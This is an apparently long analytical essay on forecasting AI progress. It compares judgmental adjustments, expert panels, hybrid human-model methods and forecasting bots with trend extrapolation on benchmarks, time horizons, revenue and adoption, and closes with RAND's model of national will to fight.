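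Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. Outside the retailer, more than a third of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. If the software forecasts sales of 600, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and actual sales are 580, the error grows from about 3% to 12%. According to the 2007 article, if the three companies had banned upward adjustments but kept downward ones, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

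Part of that difference comes from how the error is measured. A forecast that is too low cannot be wrong by more than 100% of actual sales, but a forecast of 50 for a product that sells 5 is wrong by 900%, so a few large overestimates can dominate the average. Still, the same pattern appeared in the median error, which extreme cases affect much less. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, and note that planners hear about promotions from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

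The retailer's upward adjustments raised its average error from 32% to 65%. Its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling that number a sales forecast. People forecasting AI can make the same mistake. An official who wants to be ready for fast progress may reasonably plan for an early date, but if she publishes that date as her median, readers will mistake a safety margin for a prediction. She should state her best estimate first and add the margin separately.

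Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch were more favourable to managers in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). They studied five business forecasting problems, including catalogue sales of clothing and the use of money-off coupons. In all five, combining a statistical model with the managers' forecasts worked better than using either alone. The combination explained on average nine percentage points more of the variation in results than the better of the two. They proposed giving the model and the manager equal weight, so that forecasters don't have to estimate weights.

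Equal weights work when the two sources are about equally accurate. By the pooling formula given earlier, a half-and-half average of forecasts with uncorrelated errors beats the model alone only when the manager's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3. Blattberg and Hoch's managers were evidently within this limit, perhaps because they forecast similar products season after season.

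The procedures also differed. Blattberg and Hoch averaged two separate forecasts with equal weights, whereas the planners in the later study saw the software's forecast and decided how far to adjust it. Averaging halves the effect of a bad hunch, but it also halves a justified correction for a decisive fact that the model lacks. The planners could make either adjustment in full. A forecaster can use averaging for general impressions and make full adjustments only for specific facts.

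### When experience makes an expert

Whether a judge's errors are small enough depends partly on how she learned. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuitions saved lives. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to find out where they disagreed, and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues that predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire captain sees many fires and learns within minutes whether he read one correctly. Someone who predicts politics ten years ahead has weak cues and almost no feedback. An expert's confidence doesn't show that the conditions are met, since people can feel certain when neither is.

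Forecasts of AI adoption across a whole economy fail both tests. The cues are doubtful because nobody has been able to compare early signs across several economies that have adopted general-purpose AI. Feedback takes years and may still be unclear. For example, the measured share of US firms using AI jumped when the Census Bureau changed its survey question.

Expert judgement is more reliable on smaller questions. A hospital's head of purchasing may have seen forty software projects succeed or fail. She knows that projects stall when the senior consultants were not asked first, and she usually finds out within a year whether she was right. Her view on whether radiology will be using a new program by next summer deserves real weight, but her view on the future of AI in medicine deserves no more than anyone else's, although she will probably feel equally sure of both. Forecasters should therefore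 ask such people about the decisions they see often, and use other evidence to generalise.

Daily experience with AI does not guarantee good feedback either. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial, who misjudged AI's effect on their speed, could see whether the code worked but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. Someone who works with agents all day may know which tasks the agents fail at but still misjudge how much time they save.

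### Politics, where data are thin

Kahneman and Klein argue that equations beat people where cues are weak, because an equation applies a weak cue consistently. But someone has to estimate the equation from past cases, and there are few in politics. A forecaster may have thousands of months of sales data but no earlier example of a parliament deciding whether AI systems may prescribe drugs.

The largest test of a combined approach in this area was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the US intelligence agencies' research funder IARPA ran in 2019. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe their entry, SAGE, in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*. Over eight months, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions on subjects such as battle deaths, oil prices, elections and flu cases. The 547 people on SAGE's platform saw historical data, and some of them also saw statistical forecasts.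 The other 538 were a control group and used a separate platform that showed neither. All the forecasters were paid online workers rather than specialists.

SAGE pooled the human forecasts first. It kept the most recent 40% on each question and gave more weight to people with better records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations with more sources. Then it added the statistical model's forecast, which counted as much as eight forecasters of average skill on questions with a clear data series and as much as four on other questions. On a question with a data series, the model therefore got a quarter of the weight (8/32) if 24 average forecasters had answered, and 80% if only two had. A forecaster who can consult only a few people about an AI question could use the same rule, since it gives the model more weight when there are fewer human forecasts.

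SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065, 10% better than the 0.3398 of the best method that used the control group. These scores use the version of the Brier score that doubles every figure. Benjamin and colleagues later worked out where the 0.033 difference came from.

| Step | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Apply SAGE's pooling rules to the control group's forecasts | 0.010 |
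| Add the forecasts of SAGE's own participants | 0.022 |
| Add the statistical models to the pool | 0.001 |

The last step contributed only about 3% of the gain. The biggest contribution came from adding SAGE's participants, which also roughly doubled the number of people in the pool. Some of them had seen model forecasts, so the models may have helped indirectly. However, the comparison does not show how much of the 10% came from the models and how much from the larger crowd.

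On competition questions that SAGE's strongest model could handle, pooled forecasts from people who could see a model's forecast scored 6% better than pooled forecasts from people who could not. Adding the model directly to the pool improved the score by another 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. The average participant who saw the models scored slightly worse than the average member of the control group. Only skilled forecasters gained individually from seeing them, so knowing when to trust a model seems to be a separate skill.

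On 153 questions, the models did better than a simple average of the human forecasts, though slightly worse than the best method of pooling them. The models and the people also tended to do well on different questions, which makes a second source worth adding. But Benjamin and colleagues found no feature of a question that reliably predicted which would do better. A forecaster who plans to use the formula on some questions and her own judgement on others should expect the same difficulty.

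Simple models beat complex ones in the competition, and poor data caused most of the worst machine forecasts. Only about 45% of the questions had an obvious data series. SAGE's developers built special models for events such as elections and leaders' resignations, but these either covered very few questions or performed badly.

Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock conclude from problems like these, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, that geopolitics is poorly suited to algorithms because much of the evidence is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. They think people should stay in charge of such forecasts and use algorithms to pool their answers and supply inputs. SAGE's results fit that advice well.

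### Forecasting bots

Bots built on language models make the advice less secure. A bot can read a speech or a court ruling, so it does not need anyone to turn the evidence into numbers first. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run a series of tournaments between such bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

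| Round | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean a tie. The professionals' lead was significant in three of the first four rounds but in neither of the 2026 rounds. This is strong evidence that bots have improved, but weaker evidence that they have caught up. The summer p-value implies a 95% interval of about six points on either side of the result, so the professionals could still have a real advantage of several points. The spring result was more precise, and Metaculus gave it an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

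Other contests had similar results. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on a separate test.

The objections are mostly about the test questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench includes questions such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a climate database can answer. Decision-makers more often ask about new situations with little data. It also says that nobody has checked whether the best systems make their own forecasts or mostly repackage prediction-market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an obvious interest in the answer,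 but both points are easy to check and matter for AI policy, where many questions have neither a database nor an active market.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that bots also did significantly worse on conditional questions (those with an "if" in them) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told the blog that this ability would probably improve gradually. Until someone shows that it has, bots are a doubtful source for estimates such as the chance that a hospital will want a system if the government permits it.

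*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a human forecaster, replies that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he used to think. He argues that people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a bot has time to do one. For one question, a bot built by the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster works with Preseen, so he has a stake too, but his argument explains how a machine with worse judgement than a person could still forecast as well.

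Meehl's equations won because they gave fixed weights to a few facts, whereas a bot interprets each case much as a person does, so this evidence doesn't vindicate formulas in his sense. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock may therefore be right that simple algorithms struggle with politics, but wrong that people need to stay in charge. For now, a forecaster can pool a good bot's forecasts with those of human judges, as long as she checks that the bot isn't copying a source she has already counted.

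### Adjusting an AI trend

The sales studies suggest writing down the formula's forecast before adjusting it, then recording the size of each adjustment and the reason for it. Without such a record, forecasters cannot learn which of their reasons are good. Fildes and Goodwin also surveyed 149 forecasters, and 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

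A reason should be a specific fact that the trend does not already reflect. If chips were scarce throughout the years behind the trend line, ordinary scarcity has already slowed the line, and someone who adjusts for it counts it twice. An earthquake that closes the main factory for advanced chips would be a real broken leg. Suppose it delays every new model by six months. The earlier projection from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon gave 12.4 hours after eight months, if horizons double every four months. With six of those months lost, the forecast is

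3.1 × 2^(2/4) ≈ 4.4 hours.

The adjustment is large, and anyone who disagrees can argue about the six months.

Small adjustments are rarely worth the trouble. Cotra added four or five hours to her time-horizon forecast, which is only about two months of growth at the long-run rate and much less than the uncertainty in the measurements. She made the adjustment because recent progress seemed faster, but that pattern was in the data, so she could have accounted for it by refitting the line from a later start date.

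Refitting is also risky because people give recent data too much weight. Some of the sales forecasters gave their software only the last six months of figures and had never tested whether older data would help. AI forecasters have a better reason to drop older data, because a straight line adapts more slowly than software designed to follow changing trends, but they should still test a shorter series on past data before relying on it.

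The finding about upward adjustments is the hardest to apply to AI. Sales staff hope for high sales, so they tend to forecast too high, but AI forecasters prefer different answers. An employee with shares in a laboratory or a campaigner who wants urgent regulation may lean towards rapid progress, while an economist who has built a career on slow diffusion may lean the other way. Forecasters would therefore do better to demand more evidence for adjustments that their colleagues would welcome than to follow a general rule against raising AI forecasts.

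Adoption questions may have no formula worth adjusting. SAGE's developers gave their models half as much weight on questions without a clear data series, and questions about a particular hospital or ministry rarely have one. A forecaster can start from how often comparable organisations adopted comparable tools, then consult people who have seen many such decisions and combine their answers with a fixed rule.

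Nobody has yet repeated the sales study with AI forecasts, and doing so would take a while. Suppose careful adjustments improve an AI forecast 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a coin flip, researchers would need about 200 independent adjustments, each with the original forecast on record. Adjustments that several people make to the same trend line in the same month would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because one surprise could make all of them right or all of them wrong.

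## How trends and expert panels have scored on recent AI progress

Enough AI forecasts made since late 2024 have reached their target dates for a rough comparison with the results. For some of them, we can also calculate what a simple extrapolation would have given on the same date and see whether the forecasters improved on the trend.

### Two benchmarks that outran the panel

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Between June and November 2025, LEAP's members forecast AI systems' scores on it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected the best system to reach 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Across the whole survey, superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress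 than experts.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' figure for 2030 about four years early. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, also underestimated this progress. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' answers.

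Some of the jump may come from changes to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If every one of those errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect system could have scored no more than 58% on the old version. The forecasts and the 94% therefore refer to different versions of the test.

Expert forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

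The two results probably come from different models or different sets of problems. The 33% is GPT-5.2's score on the set for the third quarter of 2025, where it solved five of 15 problems. Todd doesn't name the model or the set behind his 53%, but solving eight of 15 would give that figure. The sets are so small that the difference means little. For a model that solves five of 15 problems, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%.

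Small sets also make the experts' error look more precise than it was. When they answered, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. It was still too low, because the question counts the best score on any set and the answer can no longer be below 33%. But three extra problems are weak evidence about how fast programming ability is growing.

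### The time horizon against three trend lines

The 80% time horizon is the best benchmark for comparing the panel with a formula, because the date of the survey and the record at that date are both known. LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026 with the record at 1.5 hours, 255 days before the end of the year. At METR's 196-day doubling time for models released since 2019, the extrapolation is

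1.5 × 2^(255/196) ≈ 3.7 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for METR's other two fitting windows, both of which end with the models in METR's January table. The last column shows how high the record must be at the end of 2026 for the trend line to have a smaller error, in doublings, than the expert median.

| Forecast for 31 December 2026 | 80% horizon | Beats the experts if the record exceeds |
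|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 hours | – |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | – |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | – |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours | 6.1 hours |

All three groups gave lower medians than the slowest trend line. The experts' 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, and the public's 3 hours implies more than eight. METR then reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by just a tenth in the rest of the year, and even with a doubling time of 196 days, a rise of that size takes less than a month.

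METR changed its tasks in November, so the year-end record may never be measured on the scale the panel was forecasting. Naam's figure of about nine hours for OpenAI's models in October would favour the line fitted to data since 2024, but it is partly an extrapolation. The two slower lines probably beat the panel, since a much lower record would be enough for them to do so.

None of the trend lines predicted the jump in May, and even the fastest gives only 1.7 hours for that date. They did better than the panel because they included at least an ordinary amount of progress over the eight months.

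### A survey that came close

Another group of forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, 421 people took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, which asked them to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's review of the survey describes them as mostly junior people in AI, recruited through X and AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

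The starting scores below include results for OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open. RE-Bench scores are not percentages.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
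| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The intervals were also good. Well-calibrated intervals would contain the result about 80% of the time in the long run, and these did so 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks. However, fewer than half the respondents gave the optional intervals, which may have left out the less careful ones.

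Forecasters did worst on Cybench, where they expected only about half the gain that occurred, measured in log-odds. A few dozen people explained their answers. Some had not extrapolated from the trend and said only that the benchmark looked hard. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group had adjusted the trend for companies' willingness to publish, which made their forecasts worse.

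On SWE-bench, forecasters instead overestimated progress, expecting about twice the actual gain in log-odds. They had sensible reasons, including that developers often tune models for that benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI's reviewer agrees with those reasons and is still puzzled that the score wasn't closer to 90%.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but much of that accuracy came from errors cancelling out. The median of forecasts made before o3, when the best score was 2%, was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high.

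The reviewer, who works with benchmarks professionally, overestimated progress by more than the later respondents did. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, partly because of simulations of benchmark progress. He now thinks he read too much into the jump from 2% to about 25% within a month. A trend fitted to a benchmark's first few results can be less accurate than a guess, so there is good reason to prefer the long series behind the ECI or the time horizon.

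People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than the others did and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A forecaster's views on AGI are therefore a poor guide to how much weight to give her one-year forecasts.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is

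((0.6 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are very few, but the contrast with the benchmark results is what one would expect if these forecasters did well mainly where they had a number to extrapolate.

### Revenue beat both the people and the formulas

Past figures were also available for revenue, but almost everyone still forecast it too low. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of forecasters' 80% intervals contained it.

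Nearly half of that error may come from an outdated starting point. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The $16 billion forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times from the stated baseline. The same growth from the true baseline would give about $22 billion. The rest of the error comes from underestimating growth, since revenue actually grew 4.8 times. When a quantity is growing fast, the date of the last data point matters as much to a forecast as the growth rate.

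Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She forecast revenue of $17 billion by multiplying the survey's baseline by a growth factor.

LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the total at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. These figures can be used to calculate what simple extrapolation would have predicted.

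| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' median | $16 billion | $90 billion |
| Growth since the start of 2024 continues | $20 billion | $113 billion |
| Result | $30 billion | $105 billion by August |

The fitting window for the first extrapolation is 2024 alone, when revenue grew 3.1-fold, and for the second it is 2024 and 2025 together, when it grew 3.8-fold a year. The formula beat the people both times but was still well below the result for 2025, and for 2026 it implied only about $65 billion by the end of July. (The comparison for 2025 is rough, since the survey also included xAI.)

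Epoch AI extrapolated OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue separately, starting when each company first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the projected lines crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion each. OpenAI's revenue was just over $40 billion that month, but Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the whole price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share.

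Epoch AI called the method "aggressive" when it published the extrapolation, because such fast growth usually slows as companies get bigger. It also noted that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year and that both companies expected to grow more slowly in 2026 than the extrapolation implied. These points were true and relevant, but lowering the forecast for Anthropic because of them would have increased the error.

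The companies' own projections were also too low. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "optimistically" projected combined revenue of $85 billion by 2027. If their annualised revenue stayed at its August 2026 level, they would take in $105 billion in 2027.

Revenue is the only quantity on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion. But You and Bye estimate that the most recent doubling of total revenue took about four months, though the dates and amounts behind that estimate are uncertain. Another doubling at that speed would bring the total to $210 billion in December, close to Todd's forecast.

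### Use at work, growth and jobs

Forecasts of how much people use AI came closer. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. The panel had been working from an outdated figure, which may explain why this looks like another underestimate. The survey listed AI as assisting 2% of working hours in November 2024, which Murphy and colleagues later revised to 4.1%, the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

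The panel's forecast of 4% implied that use would double from the 2% baseline. Use grew only 1.4-fold from the revised baseline, so the panel underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth. If members had seen the revised figure and still expected use to double, they would have forecast about 8%, and Todd would have had to list this question as an overestimate.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economy-wide growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. They deserve only a little credit, because "no visible change" is the safest short-term forecast for almost any technology. The forecast also does little to distinguish people who expect fast AI progress from those who don't. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal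 for a while".

Forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4%. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that many forecasters chose a round number. Those who forecast 5% or more expected concern about jobs and safety to rise sharply, which had not happened by the end of the year.

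### Halfway between two trends

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, by a small margin. He suggests that when those leaders promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

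He also grades his own forecasts. Of his five formal forecasts on the panel, three results fell within his intervals and two were far above them. His worst error was on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize for each. He gave this a 7% chance by December 2027, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians may need years to validate it, but if they validate it, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86. AI researchers also expected a longer wait, with a median forecast of about 2054 among more than 1,000 surveyed in December 2024. LEAP's experts look better on this question, because they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

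Todd traces his errors mainly to the choice of trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the previous year's faster rate or return to the older one, and his forecasts often ended up about halfway between the two. Progress then continued at the faster rate. He had also been thinking in percentage points instead of log-odds. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

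This diagnosis fits Todd better than it fits the panel. A growth rate halfway between those since 2019 and since 2024 gives an 80% horizon of 6.4 hours at the end of 2026, and he forecast 6. The medians of all three LEAP groups were below the projection from the slower rate, so the groups had not split the difference. Either they expected progress to slow or, like some of the Cybench forecasters, they did not calculate a trend.

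Choosing a point between two trends was also reasonable in early 2025. If the older rate had returned, Todd's forecast would have been too fast. By his own account, his mistake was to give too little weight to the faster trend and hardly any to further acceleration. Cotra underestimated further acceleration even later, in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year already seemed clearly too conservative by early March, although she had adjusted it upwards from the long-run trend.

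### How the writers of AI 2027 graded their scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked the dated predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027. It scored each measurable quantity by its pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The writers then applied the slower pace to the rest of the timetable. The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so this period would start at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The writers also expect slower growth in computing power and staff, which shifts their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

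The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The writers preferred the 65% because they considered computing power a weaker measure of progress than capabilities.

The score for one prediction depends on which version of the forecast is used. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the writers originally published, which contained an error. A reader who saw that curve in April 2025 would call the prediction too fast, but the writers can fairly say that their model was on schedule.

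The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

By August 2026 the writers put the pace at 70% to 90%, which Todd cites as a reason to rank AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Revenue helped raise the figure, as the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was making around $65 billion. Part of the improvement may also come from a change in what the writers graded, because the later figure leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench.

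The rest of the timetable requires much faster progress. A central run at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Getting there from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May would take more than five doublings in under eight months. A scenario can stay close to schedule for a year and a half and still be badly wrong about the acceleration its main conclusion depends on.

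### Why a mid-course review finds underestimates

Todd finds that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress, while Epoch AI finds that the 2025 survey was about right on three benchmarks (if OSWorld counts as about right), too low on one and too high on another. Differences in timing and respondents affect the comparison. The AI Digest respondents probably followed AI more closely than the average LEAP member.

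A record score can only go up. If a panel forecasts 75% by 2030 and a system reaches 94% in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too low. If the best system is still at 50% in 2026, the forecast might be too high, but this can't be confirmed until 2030. A review partway through the forecast period will therefore find underestimates and miss overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often. This applies to the questions on FrontierMath in 2030, LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and the 80% horizon in 2026. Epoch AI reviewed its questions after they closed, when errors in both directions were visible, and its results were more mixed.

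The misses are not independent either. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon, revenue and use at work all came in above the forecasts, but one cause, such as a better way of training models to reason, could have raised all five. They may therefore amount to little more than one surprise. The chance of all five landing above the forecasts would be 1 in 32 only if each had even odds and they were independent. Progress also stayed fast over this period, so anyone who forecast that the recent trend would continue would have looked accurate whatever their reasons, and would have been wrong if 2025 had brought a slowdown.

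An older set of forecasts partly answers that objection. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament whose answers Hadshar later put into Epoch AI's model. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had resolved. The institute found that superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall and that both groups had underestimated AI progress, so the error predates the past two years. The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests they were not pessimistic about technology in general. A-general rule of forecasting faster progress would have made their climate forecasts worse.

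Most of the graders also have a stake in the result. Todd publishes a newsletter about AGI, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and its staff worked with Epoch AI and AI Digest on the review of the survey. They have been open about their errors, and anyone can check the scores. The greater risk is bias in which forecasts they choose to discuss and how they combine the grades. For example, scores for a single scenario ranged from 65% to 84%.

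Some forecasting questions may never have a clear answer. LEAP asks its members to predict which of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) the panel will choose in 2030 as the closest match to the world. The members are forecasting the panel's opinion, but their forecasts are easy to misread as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that readers found an error in how the institute had reported this question, and that the institute revised its account.

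### What could separate the views by the end of 2028

Of the disagreements that measurement could settle soon, the widest is about when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a system would do so with 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The length of task that AI can complete was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and it will reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubles every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubles every seven. If no system has reached eight hours by the end of 2027, both trend lines will have been wrong by at least ten months, and the superforecasters' median will have been closer. To compare the result with these forecasts, METR would have to test some older models on its new tasks.

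Revenue forecasts will take a little longer to test. You and Bye contrast continued growth of about threefold a year with the usual slowdown of a maturing industry, in which revenue doubles in one year and grows 50% in the next. From $105 billion in August 2026, the first path leads to $315 billion in August 2027 and $945 billion in August 2028, and the second leads to $210 billion and then $315 billion. Accounting differences might explain the gap in 2027, but they could not explain a threefold gap in 2028.

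Surveys of AI use at work are probably too imprecise to test the trend against the experts' forecast. If use keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, AI will assist with about 11% of work at the end of 2027. On a steady path to the LEAP experts' forecast of 18% by 2030, it would assist with 9%. A survey could easily miss that difference, since the estimate for November 2024 had a range of five percentage points.

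A fairer comparison would also require recording the trend extrapolation in advance, because at present a critic can choose which period of data to fit after seeing the result. LEAP could publish an extrapolation for each numerical question on the day it opens, state the period used, and score it alongside the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public when the question closes.

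## Can willingness to deploy and political will be judged in advance?

Forecasters can compare a prediction of next year's revenue with a trend line, but they have no trend line for whether a company will release a model or a government will permit one. Military analysts have worked for much longer on a similar problem, which they call assessing the will to fight. Their misjudgements of Afghanistan and Ukraine renewed the search for a way to assess it before a war starts.

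### RAND's model of national will

The US Army asked RAND how to assess and influence other countries' will to fight. RAND (2018) responded with a model of national will, meaning a government's determination to continue a war when success looks less likely or the sacrifices grow. Its researchers took 42 variables from the literature and interviews, then kept the 15 they thought most useful to the Army.

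| | Political | Economic | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that drive a government's decisions | Stakes, cohesion among leaders, civil-military relations, popular support, allies | Leverage over other countries | Capabilities |
| Background conditions that change slowly | Type of government, national identity | Resilience | Length of the war |
| Means of strengthening or weakening will | Diplomacy and defence contacts, indoctrination and messaging | Sanctions and incentives | Casualties |

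To use the model, an analyst answers a set question about each variable and records the answer as a code, which makes wars easier to compare. She does this for the start of the war, a turning point when expectations of victory changed, and the end. RAND rated 15 past conflicts this way.

The analyst assesses political will from three kinds of behaviour: the sacrifices a government makes, its readiness to change strategy, and the risks it takes. Sending more troops after meeting unexpected resistance is a sign of strong will. She always compares a government with its opponent, because any government still fighting has some will to fight.

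RAND does not add the ratings into a score, and a simple total would mislead if its hypotheses are right. Heavy casualties may weaken an enemy's will by wearing it down, or strengthen it by convincing the enemy that its survival is at stake. RAND also expects strongly democratic and strongly totalitarian governments to sustain a war better than those in between, so more democracy could raise or lower the rating depending on where a country starts.

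No one could reliably estimate weights from these cases either. With 15 wars and 15 variables, an equation with one weight per variable can usually fit any set of outcomes exactly, even random ones. Having three ratings per war adds little, because ratings of the same war are closely related.

In RAND's cases, will was consistently greater where popular support was high. Military capabilities, which dominated prewar estimates of Ukraine, were among the variables least often identified as an influence on will. But the researchers rated each war knowing how it had ended, which can easily bias a judgement about morale at the start.

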